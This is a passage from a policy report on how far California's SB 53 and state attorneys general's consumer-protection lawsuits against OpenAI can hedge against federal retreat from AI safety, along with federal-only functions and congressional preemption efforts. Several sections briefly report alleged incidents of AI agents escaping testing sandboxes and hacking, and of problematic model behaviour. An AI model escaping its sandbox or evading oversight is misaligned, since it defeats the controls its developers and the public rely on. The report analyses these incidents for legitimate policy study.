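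Josephson used this reasoning to estimate that rules on training data had about an 80% chance of spreading from California, partly because developers cannot tell which data came from Californians. He gave only about 20% to rules requiring safety features in models above a computing threshold, because he thought developers could split off a separate version late in training and there was little public will to regulate large models. The point about public will now looks weaker, since three states have passed laws that use a computing threshold. The ability to split off a version would still matter for a required safety feature, but it has little bearing on a disclosure law like SB 53.

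### Duties that spread and duties that stay

| Duty | Who benefits outside the state |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Everyone, because anyone can read it |
| Follow the framework | Everyone, if the company runs one safety program |
| Build a shutdown mechanism into a model | Users of that model everywhere, unless the company makes a separate version |
| Report incidents to state officials in confidence | Few people, unless the officials share or act on the reports |
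| Protect whistleblowers | The public, if protected employees speak up |
| Tell users that a chatbot is an AI | Possibly nobody, because a company can show the notice only to the state's residents |

Of SB 53's requirements, the published framework most easily has effects outside California. In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to publish its plan for complying with the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. People in any state can read it, and a prosecutor in Ohio, for example, could cite a false statement in it.

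A shutdown mechanism would impose more on people in other states. The Carnegie Endowment notes that SB 1047 would have required one. For a company with a single model, that would have changed the product for every customer.

Notices to users are the easiest duty to confine to one state, since a website can usually estimate where a visitor is. But Siegmann and Anderljung see a modest chance that companies will label AI-generated content even in places that don't require it, because removing a label used elsewhere could look dishonest.

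Companies can also help a rule become law in other places. Bradford observes that businesses that have paid to meet a strict standard often lobby for it at home so that their competitors have to meet it too. OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the Illinois bill fits this pattern, though companies may also support state bills to influence their contents. A San Jose employment lawyer told the Daily Journal that other states were borrowing key principles from California's AI laws without copying the laws in full.

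### Where the developers are

OpenAI and Anthropic are both based in San Francisco and expanding there, according to KTVU's *San Francisco-based Anthropic files for IPO with $965 billion valuation*. Meta and Google are also based in California. Google has long done much of its AI research in London, but The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026) reported in August that the company was concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now leads the work, had moved there, although Google said London remained an important hub. Microsoft, based in Washington State, is the main exception among the five companies that Brookings names as subject to SB 53.

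The concentration of AI developers in California makes the state's law easier to enforce. A company can face almost any claim in its home state's courts, while courts elsewhere generally need a link between the claim and their own state. California investigators can ask a local judge to enforce a subpoena against a San Francisco company, but Illinois investigators may need a California court's help to get documents or question witnesses. Whistleblower protection also depends on where people work, and many of the employees who assess these developers' models work in California.

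Brookings concludes that SB 53 effectively sets a national compliance standard because most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to follow different safety practices in different states. This argument is convincing for frameworks and transparency reports, but it applies less to incident reports, which go only to California, and to employees in other states.

### Leaving California

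Companies can move their headquarters fairly easily. By June 2026, more Fortune 500 companies were based in Texas than in California (KTRH, *More Fortune 500 Companies Are Now Based In Texas Rather Than California*, 2026). Elon Musk's companies are the best-known examples. Tesla moved its headquarters to Austin in 2021 amid frustration with pandemic lockdowns, and in July 2024 Musk said that SpaceX and the social network X would also move to Texas (Fortune, 2024).

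Engineers have proved harder to move. Tesla kept an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. Three weeks after Musk's announcement about X, that company's chief executive told San Francisco staff they would move to offices in San Jose and Palo Alto, and her note did not mention Texas, according to Fortune.

The clearest test is xAI, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026. SpaceX has its headquarters in Starbase, Texas, but xAI is still in California. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, says the engineers who design and train its Grok models work in Palo Alto, a location chosen to "attract and retain top AI research talent". *Inside the real estate supporting SpaceX's growth ambitions* (Boswell, Carlisle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site has grown since late 2025 to nearly 200,000 square feet. SB 53 was already law by then, so it evidently did not deter an owner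 who had moved other headquarters out of the state.

These cases do not show how a company would respond to a much stricter law. SB 53 places little burden on a large developer, so researchers and executives have little reason to relocate. They would have a much stronger reason if a law stopped their company from training its next model.

Leaving California would not automatically end a developer's duties either. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by what it has trained and does not require it to be based in California, although the Constitution limits how far a state can regulate outsiders. A move would mainly make enforcement harder.

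Training a model in another state does even less to avoid California's SB 53, which counts the computing operations used for a model wherever the computers are. SpaceX trains Grok in data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and Southaven, Mississippi, but the people who run that work are in Palo Alto.

### Withholding models, open weights and foreign developers

A company might avoid a state's law by refusing to serve its residents. In 2018, Google blocked users in Illinois and Texas, which have strict laws on biometric data, from a feature that matched selfies with famous portraits. The feature was small, and Google could easily switch it off by location. No leading developer appears to have withheld a frontier model from Californians because of SB 53.

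Withholding a model from customers in California would be a poor way for a developer based there to avoid SB 53, because the law also requires summaries of the risks from a model's internal use. Withholding might work better against New York's RAISE Act, which applies only to models with a link to the state. A company with no staff working on its models in New York might escape the act by refusing customers there, but it would also have to stop other businesses from selling New Yorkers products built on its models. Siegmann and Anderljung expect developers of general-purpose models to build in compliance instead, so that products based on their models meet the rules by default.

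California has less control over open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The developer still has to publish a transparency report by the release date. After release, people anywhere can run or modify copies, and neither the developer nor the state can recall them. The developer may never learn of an accident involving a copy and so be unable to report it.

State law is hardest to enforce against a foreign developer with no staff or assets in California. SB 53 could cover a Chinese company that had trained a large enough model, but California would struggle to question its engineers or collect a penalty. Market pressure would help only if the company earned money from Californian customers, and free downloads don't bring in revenue. The law therefore protects Americans much better against failures at OpenAI or Google than at a foreign company that gives its models away.

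### One state's voters and everyone's rules

Critics object that California's laws can bind companies nationwide, which is the same reach that supporters value. The R Street Institute's *America's AI future lies in the hands of California's governor* warned that a group of state AI bills would in practice subject every American technology company to California's laws unless Congress overrode them. Reason's *AI Could Become the Next Victim of the 'Sacramento Effect'* made a similar complaint about an earlier AI bill. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, compared state policy to a laboratory experiment and told Reason, "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment." He cited California rules on automated decisions, which he said forced companies across the country to redesign their products.

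A state law that binds developers nationwide creates a democratic problem. Texans cannot vote for California's legislators, but they may pay more for a model, or wait longer for it, because of what those legislators decide. When companies follow the strictest rule everywhere, Texas can add requirements but cannot cancel California's, so voters who want lighter rules have no remedy at the state level.

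Texans do have a say in Congress, which can override SB 53, and the R Street Institute wants it to do so. Until it does, removing California's rule would not give Texans a say. Executives whom Texans also didn't elect, at a handful of companies mostly in California, would decide how much to tell the public about their models' dangers and whether to keep their own safety promises.

This reply is weaker for a burdensome rule, such as California's proposed "speed limits" on AI development, than for SB 53. Congress passes few major laws, so such a rule could last for years even if most Americans opposed it.

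## State attorneys general and existing consumer protection law

Between June and November 2026, ten states sued OpenAI over the safety of its products or its testing. Only one of them, California, has a frontier AI law, and its suit relies on older statutes. The states mostly sued under consumer protection laws, which are general statutes against unfair or deceptive business practices. These laws may be the most durable part of the state hedge, because they need no new legislation and attorneys general of both parties use them. But legislators wrote them to protect buyers from dishonest sellers, and it is unclear how well they can prevent a catastrophe.

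### How a consumer protection case works

Every state has a consumer protection statute, and many resemble the one that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. A practice is generally deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decisions, such as whether a product is safe for a child. The attorney general usually does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

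A practice can be unfair even if the company said nothing false. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI sets out a common three-part test: the practice causes substantial injury, consumers could not reasonably have avoided it, and its benefits do not outweigh it. Florida also cites a looser test, under which a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is immoral, unethical or substantially injurious to consumers. The state alleges, among other unfair practices, that OpenAI offered a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing". A court that accepted this claim would in effect create a duty to test AI products under a statute that does not mention AI.

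Before suing, an attorney general can usually issue a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena that requires a company to hand over documents or answer questions. This power is especially useful against AI developers because outsiders know so little about unreleased models. The FTC also has this power. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* cites an Axios report that the agency sent demands of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026, asking for documents on security incidents and safeguards.

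If the state wins, a court can order the company to change its conduct, compensate consumers and pay civil penalties. Florida's maximum is $10,000 for each willful violation, and "willful" includes cases where the company should have known its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The total depends on how the court counts violations. For ten misleading advertisements, the maximum penalty would be $100,000 if the court counted each advertisement once, but $10 billion if it counted a violation for each of a million users. A court is unlikely to go that far, but the uncertainty gives companies a reason to settle.

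The states' litigation against Meta shows how large a settlement can be. Forty-two attorneys general began it in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (Newsroom America, 2026). *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to pay $18 billion over children's safety. Newsroom America reports that the same legal approach won only $942 million from the company, so the two reports may be counting different awards.

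### How safety claims become evidence

A state building a deception case can start by comparing a company's statements about safety with what the company did. Florida's complaint against OpenAI opens with a screenshot from ChatGPT's website saying that the chatbot was "built with safety in mind", according to Mealey's *Florida Files Negligence, Strict Liability Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). Florida also quotes OpenAI's assurances to parents, and alleges that the chatbot helped people plan shootings and encouraged others to kill themselves.

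Some of the statements concern more distant dangers. In 2023, OpenAI said a new "superalignment" team would use 20% of its computing power over four years to find ways to control AI smarter than humans. Florida alleges that the work received only 1% to 2%, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. Florida also says that OpenAI spent one week on a safety evaluation of GPT-4o that needed months, so that it could release the model a day before a Google launch.

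Other states have included escaped AI agents in their deception claims. One of Arizona's five counts alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its testing sandboxes and hid the resulting hacking from consumers. The California Attorney General makes a similar claim about OpenAI's assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight.

These claims may fail if the statements did not matter to consumers. A parent might well choose ChatGPT because OpenAI calls it safe for teenagers, but few people choose a chatbot by how much computing power its maker devotes to alignment research. The states could answer that consumers care whether a company can control its products, and that such promises add to a general impression of safety. How courts resolve this will largely determine whether deception law can be applied to catastrophic risk.

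Developers can also protect themselves from deception claims by promising less. Hiding a known danger can be deceptive too, but it is harder to prove than a broken promise. SB 53 makes it harder to stay silent by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks. If Congress displaced SB 53, developers could withdraw those frameworks, and consumer protection cases would lose some of their best evidence.

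### From letters to lawsuits

Attorneys general began by sending letters. In August 2025, 44 of them warned twelve recipients, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). That December, attorneys general sent another bipartisan letter demanding better quality control and safeguards for vulnerable users, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* (2025).

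Letters like these have no legal force, but they make it harder for a company to claim that it could not have known about the problem. They can also lead to talks. In September 2025, California Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was "encouraged" by a conversation with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman about children's safety and by steps the company had taken, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Fourteen months later, he sued OpenAI over its escaped agents.

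| Date | State | Defendant | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Kentucky | Character Technologies | Consumer protection |
| May 1, 2026 | Pennsylvania | Character Technologies | Medical licensing |
| June 1, 2026 | Florida | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Consumer protection, negligence, product liability, public nuisance |
| October 14, 2026 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | OpenAI | Mainly consumer protection |
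| November 16, 2026 | California | OpenAI | Unfair competition, public nuisance |

The first two suits in the table target the company behind Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional personalities. Kentucky accused it of exposing minors to harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026). In Pennsylvania, a chatbot allegedly posed as a licensed doctor and gave medical advice to a state investigator, Spotlight PA (2026) reported. The plaintiff there is the State Board of Medicine, not the attorney general, and it is suing under the state's Medical Practice Act, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026). States therefore have other general laws they can apply to AI, though licensing rules have little to do with catastrophic risk.

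Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants to hold OpenAI CEO Sam Altman personally liable and has opened a criminal investigation. OpenAI moved the case to federal court because the complaint mentions the federal children's privacy law. Florida replied that it was making only state-law claims, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026).

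In September, the federal judge returned the case to state court. Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026) reports that she also rejected "complete preemption", a rare doctrine under which a federal statute turns a state claim into a federal one. OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law displaces Florida's claims. Florida had less success in an earlier suit against Meta, where it did sue under the federal privacy law. Bloomberg Government's *Florida AG Unable to Shift Meta Child Privacy Case to Home Turf* reports that a judge ruled that this law generally requires states to sue where the defendant is located. States that want their own judges and juries to decide a case therefore have good reason to rely on state law alone.

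The Hugging Face attack in July 2026 widened the dispute beyond chatbots and children. Within weeks, Iowa led fifteen states in demanding an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In their letter, the states raised possible violations of consumer protection law and told OpenAI to preserve documents.

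Iowa and seven other states sued OpenAI on October 14, each in its own courts. Their core allegation is that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests and failing to protect minors. They say the company designed the chatbot to be agreeable and seem compassionate, and that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and in some cases encouraged people to harm themselves or others. Some states added claims under their own laws. Montana, for example, used its privacy statute, and Iowa seeks higher penalties for harm to older residents.

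OpenAI responded that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and break reminders. It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The second point is fair, because none of these ten suits would impose any duty on Anthropic or Meta, which have also disclosed hacking incidents.

When California sued OpenAI in November, Bonta wrote that the company had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI said it had improved safety since the summer (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026). All ten suits are at an early stage. Florida's, the oldest, was still undecided in mid-November (Digital Policy Alert, 2026).

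### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware gained influence over OpenAI's safety decisions through their authority to supervise how charities use their assets. OpenAI began as a nonprofit incorporated in Delaware and based in San Francisco. In December 2024, it proposed turning its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and ending the nonprofit's oversight. The two attorneys general could have gone to court to stop the change. OpenAI was also short of time, because half of a $40 billion investment from SoftBank depended on its lifting the cap on investors' profits by early 2026, as the Florida Attorney General notes.

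OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in control, after talks with both offices. On October 28, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, announced that they would not oppose the restructuring. In return, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- The nonprofit appoints the for-profit company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security matters, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
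- The nonprofit's safety and security committee can require safeguards or stop the release of a model. The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

OpenAI also promised to stay in California, which makes it easier for the state to enforce its laws against the company.

The power to stop a release goes beyond anything in SB 53, but it belongs to OpenAI's own committee, and the attorneys general cannot use it themselves. The conditions also did not prevent the Hugging Face attack, which came less than nine months later and involved models that OpenAI had not released. Other states cannot easily repeat the method, because Google, Meta and Anthropic did not begin as charities and do not need an attorney general's consent to restructure.

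### Orders that could change how models are built

Most consumer protection orders would change how a company advertises a product or treats its users. Florida went much further on September 28, when it requested a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) lists Florida's other requests, which include barring minors in the state from ChatGPT and stopping the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

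Walker and Lotz (2026), in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, report that Florida's motion cites an investigation by OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers into tens of thousands of cases of problematic model behavior. Most of the cases investigated so far are not known to have done real-world damage. Florida also uses OpenAI's calls for regulation against it, writing in the motion that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". By then, OpenAI had said it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards.

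Some of the October suits also ask courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

These requests face serious difficulties. Courts usually limit an injunction to the illegal conduct, so the obvious remedy for a misleading safety claim is an order to stop making it. To halt training, a state would need to show that the training itself is unfair or dangerous. California's public nuisance claim may suit this purpose better, because it concerns danger to the public and does not require anyone to have bought a product. A judge must also write an order that the company can understand and obey. There is no accepted way to prove that a model is aligned with human values, so an order requiring such proof could amount to an indefinite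 ban.

If a Florida circuit judge stopped OpenAI's training, the order would also affect users in every other state, and the judge would have less democratic backing than California's legislature had when it passed SB 53. Free speech is another likely defense. OpenAI has already raised the First Amendment in a private suit over a shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

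A settlement is a more plausible way to change how OpenAI develops models. The company could agree to outside audits, better monitoring of its agents during training and prompt notice when they escape. A court could then enforce those promises, which would give states some of the verification that SB 53 lacks. But a settlement would bind only OpenAI and might take years, since the states' litigation against Meta took about three.

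### How durable this protection is

The bipartisan use of consumer protection law strengthens the hedge considerably. Democratic governors signed all three frontier AI laws, but eight of the ten attorneys general suing OpenAI are Republicans, as are all fifteen who wrote about the Hugging Face attack. These Republicans acted while a president of their own party opposed state AI regulation. Partisan federalism would not predict this, so some state enforcement might continue whichever party controls the White House.

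Fifty separate attorneys general are also harder to stop than three similar statutes. If one loses interest or loses a case, the others can continue. A federal withdrawal would not affect their authority, and drafts of federal preemption laws often leave general state laws in place.

Attorneys general, however, do not have to act. Most are elected, and a new one can drop a predecessor's case or settle it for little. They have more political reason to pursue children's safety, which is popular with voters and involves identifiable victims, than a security flaw in an unreleased model, which has no victims and draws little voter interest until something goes wrong. Developers' duties under SB 53, by contrast, apply whether or not the attorney general is interested in AI.

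Consumer protection law also usually responds to harm that has already happened. This is tolerable for misleading advertisements, because a company can refund its customers, but no penalty could undo a catastrophe. The threat of a penalty might still make developers more careful, but Florida's complaint values OpenAI at over $850 billion, and a settlement as large as Levy's figure for Meta would be only about 2% of that.

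The more a state demands in a consumer protection case, the easier the case is to challenge. An order to stop calling ChatGPT safe is ordinary consumer protection. But if a court told OpenAI how to train its models, the company could argue that the state was using consumer protection law to regulate AI. A federal law that exempted general statutes from preemption might not protect this use of them. In *Geier*, the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety policy preempted an ordinary negligence claim.

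## Safety functions that states cannot supply

State AI laws and lawsuits work by pressuring companies. Some protection against dangerous AI depends instead on powers and information that only a national government has, such as control over exports and classified knowledge of weapons. If the federal government stopped using them, states could replace a few with better laws and more staff, but they could not replace the rest however much they spent.

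### Powers the Constitution keeps from the states

The federal government restricts exports of advanced AI chips to keep them from rivals such as China. No state could do this, because the Constitution gives Congress the power over foreign commerce. In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down even a Massachusetts law that restricted the state's own purchases from companies doing business in Burma, because it interfered with federal sanctions. The Trump administration still uses export controls, and in June 2026 it used them to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

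States cannot make treaties, and they need Congress's consent to make binding agreements with foreign governments. Informal cooperation is easier. The federal center that tests AI models has a memorandum of understanding with Britain's AI Security Institute on sharing research and tests, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. California could seek a similar one, but Britain would probably not share secrets with a state government.

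States also cannot set rules for military and intelligence use of AI, because they cannot regulate the federal government's own operations. SB 53 reflects this limit by excluding lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. If a president dropped the limits on AI in weapons, no state law could restore them.

### Work that needs secret information

A biologist without a security clearance can check whether a model explains published research correctly. But judging whether the model has worked out something that weapons programs keep secret takes knowledge that few people outside the federal government are allowed to have.

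Even the federal center relies on other agencies for this knowledge. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes its job as leading unclassified evaluations and coordinating with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. A state that wanted to test models for weapons risks would have to do without those partners and could not easily hire their contractors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) names several federally funded research centers with experience in AI and cybersecurity, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory, but notes that their agreements with federal sponsors restrict outside work.

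States also depend largely on federal agencies for threat intelligence. California's Office of Emergency Services houses a State Threat Assessment Center and a cybersecurity center. In March 2026 the office's acting director, Tina Curry, told legislators that both were in "real time connection" with federal partners and the intelligence community, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5* (2026). California can investigate attacks on its own hospitals and utilities, but it has no foreign intelligence service, so more state funding would not replace the federal intelligence if agencies stopped sharing it.

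States can do more to protect model weights from foreign governments. As the National Law Review explains, SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, and a legislature could also set a minimum standard. But a state cannot warn a company that a particular foreign intelligence service is trying to break in.

California has also chosen to collect less information about safety incidents than it could. According to the California Assembly, late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. The theft of model weights now counts only if it leads to death or injury, so a foreign government could copy a model without the developer having to report it to the state. The legislature could require these reports without access to any secret information.

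### Emergency powers

The main barrier to state emergency powers over a dangerous AI system is the lack of a suitable law. States have broad authority to protect public safety, and their courts can issue urgent orders, but SB 53 gives no official the power to stop a model. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. CSIS found that none of the newer frontier bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept that provision. A state with the power to stop a model would also need experts to advise on when to use it. An order that cut off users across the country would invite a constitutional challenge.

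The federal government has not been especially careful in its own use of emergency power. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) called the ban on foreigners using Fable "chaotic". The federal center appears to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, but Transformer reports that the results had little influence. The decision came out of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

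### What the federal testing center still does

MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* described the June 2025 renaming of Biden's AI Safety Institute as a continuation of its core mission. By the fall of 2026, the center had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Three of the federal AI testing center's five testing agreements date from May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed up, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The center tests whether models can hack computers or help make weapons, according to SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months*. Federal testing has therefore continued despite the reversal of January 2025, which ended a reporting duty.

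But the center has become less stable and less open. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the director of the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has filled in since. In June the administration told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a letter that month (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He pointed out that the center had publicly exposed security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and asked that it be free to publish where possible. The halt may not be total, because NIST still lists an assessment of a Chinese model released in mid-June.

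Control of the center has also moved toward the White House. In October the administration planned to have three of the center's senior officials report to two presidential advisers, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics quoted in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) fear that officials could soften the center's findings to please the industry. Others think the move could bring the center more influence and money.

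A separate federal process is even harder for outsiders to judge. Trump's June order told security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking ability. Rozen reported in August that the details were final (*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, 2026), but the framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to count. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the agency both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

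### Staff, money and powers compared

The federal center is small, but the state bodies that receive developers' reports are much smaller. The California figures below are from the governor's 2026–27 budget proposal, as reported in the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026).

| Body | Staff for this work | Yearly budget | Powers over developers |
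|---|---|---|---|
| Federal testing center | Less than a third of its British counterpart's | About $15 million in fiscal 2026 | Tests models if developers agree |
| California Office of Emergency Services | 2 positions proposed | $618,000 proposed | Receives incident reports and risk summaries |
| California Department of Justice | 8 positions proposed | $2.2 million proposed | Investigates and sues |
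| New York's DIGIT office | First full-time hire in September 2026 | Paid for by large developers | Registers developers and writes regulations |

A third of the federal center's $15 million was a loan that covered only fiscal years 2025 and 2026, which may be why ABC News reported in November that its yearly allocation was $10 million. In January, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the administration then asked Congress to raise the center's base budget from $11 million to $28 million, partly to test for chemical and biological threats.

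The think tank IFP estimates that the federal center would need $84 million a year to do everything Trump's AI Action Plan assigns it, or $26 million for a basic version. California could afford the basic version. It would cost about nine times what the governor proposed for SB 53, but only about 5% of the $484 million that the Office of Emergency Services was due to receive from the state's general fund. A California center would get less for its money than a federal one, because IFP's estimate assumes that other federal departments would help design the weapons tests.

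Hiring would be difficult too. IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year, even at a government salary well below what AI companies pay. California's proposal works out to about $309,000 for each of the two positions at the Office of Emergency Services. The state therefore seems willing to pay for expertise, but in March it planned to hire very few experts.

The powers in the table matter as much as the budgets. Neither the federal government nor California has put technical expertise and legal power in one place. The federal center has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but Transformer notes that companies and other federal agencies have no legal duty to listen to them. California's attorney general can sue a developer but has few people who could test a model.

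### Whether state law preserves the wrong things

These limits support a serious objection to the hedge, which is that SB 53 may preserve little that matters even if it outlasts any president and companies obey it. In a crisis, someone has to establish whether the danger is real, find out who might exploit it and stop them. A federal reversal could end all of this while every state AI law stayed in force. Companies would still publish safety reports, but nobody in government could check them, so people might feel safer than they were.

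Supporters reply that state laws produce the evidence a later federal government would need to start again. Singer and colleagues argue that California's experience can inform federal policy. A new administration would inherit several years of published safety frameworks and risk assessments, along with California's anonymized incident reports. Investigators could also ask for the unredacted originals of the published documents, because companies must keep them for longer than a presidential term.

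This would help a new government write rules but would not give it a working laboratory. Running a test takes different skills from reading a company's summary of one, and experienced federal testers who left would be hard to replace quickly.

### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose that in early 2027 a developer in San Francisco is eight weeks from releasing a new frontier model. Its testers find that the model gives an untrained person serious help with making a biological weapon. Nobody has misused the model yet.

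Under Biden's order, the company would have had to report this result to the Commerce Department. Now it can decide whether to tell federal officials. If it does, the federal center can run its own tests and ask specialists in other departments whether the help is real. The classified process might not apply, because the June order defines the models it covers by their "advanced cyber capabilities", and this one may be dangerous only in biology. Alarmed officials could still press the company to wait. Transformer reports that the administration delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. The administration could also block foreign users, but that would not stop users in the United States.

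Under SB 53, California would learn little before the release. The company need not report the finding as a critical safety incident, because it has not hurt anyone. If staff are already using the model internally, the Office of Emergency Services should receive a confidential summary of the risks, but perhaps not for three months. The public summary is due only when the model comes out, and the company could redact the details to protect public safety, as it probably should in this case.

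The state's best chance of finding out in time would be for an employee on the safety team to warn the attorney general at once, and SB 53 would protect that employee from retaliation. The attorney general's staff would then have a few weeks to find biologists who could assess the claim and to persuade a judge to delay the release, probably under an older law such as public nuisance. The staff would have no right to see the classified information that might settle whether the danger was real.

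The skeptic is therefore right about the emergency, because evidence that helps a government write better rules in 2029 would not stop a release in 2027. But SB 53 would have some effect before anyone in government knew of the problem. If the company's framework promised to test for biological risks and to withhold a dangerous model until it had safeguards, skipping either step would break the law under any president. A large developer might worry more about a public lawsuit than about the fine.

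The federal system that lapsed was weaker than the one the skeptic compares the states with, because Biden's reporting duty did not let the government stop a release. California could replace much of that duty by requiring developers to report dangerous test results before release and by hiring people who understand them. It would still need federal experts to check those results against classified weapons information, and a president could refuse to provide that help.

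## Attempts in Congress to override state AI laws

Congress can override every state AI law at once, which no president can do alone. Republicans tried and failed twice in 2025, with proposals that would have put little or nothing in place of the state laws. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would instead bar some state laws for three years and impose federal safety duties, many copied from California's SB 53. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December 2026.

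### The 2025 moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's budget bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium that would have stopped states from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the moratorium would have spared state laws that make it easier to develop or use AI, as well as general laws that treat AI like anything else. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that it would have replaced all other state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

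The moratorium's supporters put it in the budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill by simple majority. But everything in a budget bill must affect federal spending or revenue, and a plain ban on state laws affects neither. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of receiving federal broadband money. Opponents said this endangered the states' shares of a $42 billion program, while Cruz said it applied only to $500 million in new funds. Either way, a rich state such as California could have refused the money and kept its laws, so the Senate version was less of a threat to state AI laws than the House version.

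Several prominent Republicans opposed the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected that it would stop states from protecting their citizens. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the House bill but said afterward that she had not known it contained the moratorium and would otherwise have voted no. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee wanted to protect children's safety laws and her state's law against AI imitations of musicians' voices.

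Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a compromise at the end of June. It shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted laws on children's safety and on people's voices and likenesses, but only if those laws did not place an undue or disproportionate burden on AI. A company could have used that condition against almost any exempted law that required it to change its product. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

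Senators opposed preemption less than the vote suggests. Cruz voted with the majority because the moratorium had no chance once the compromise collapsed. Blackburn did not object to national rules either. In March 2026, her office published a draft bill whose full name includes the goal of eliminating "regulatory interstate chaos". Its first title would legally require chatbot developers to take reasonable care.

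### The defense bill and the White House's recommendations

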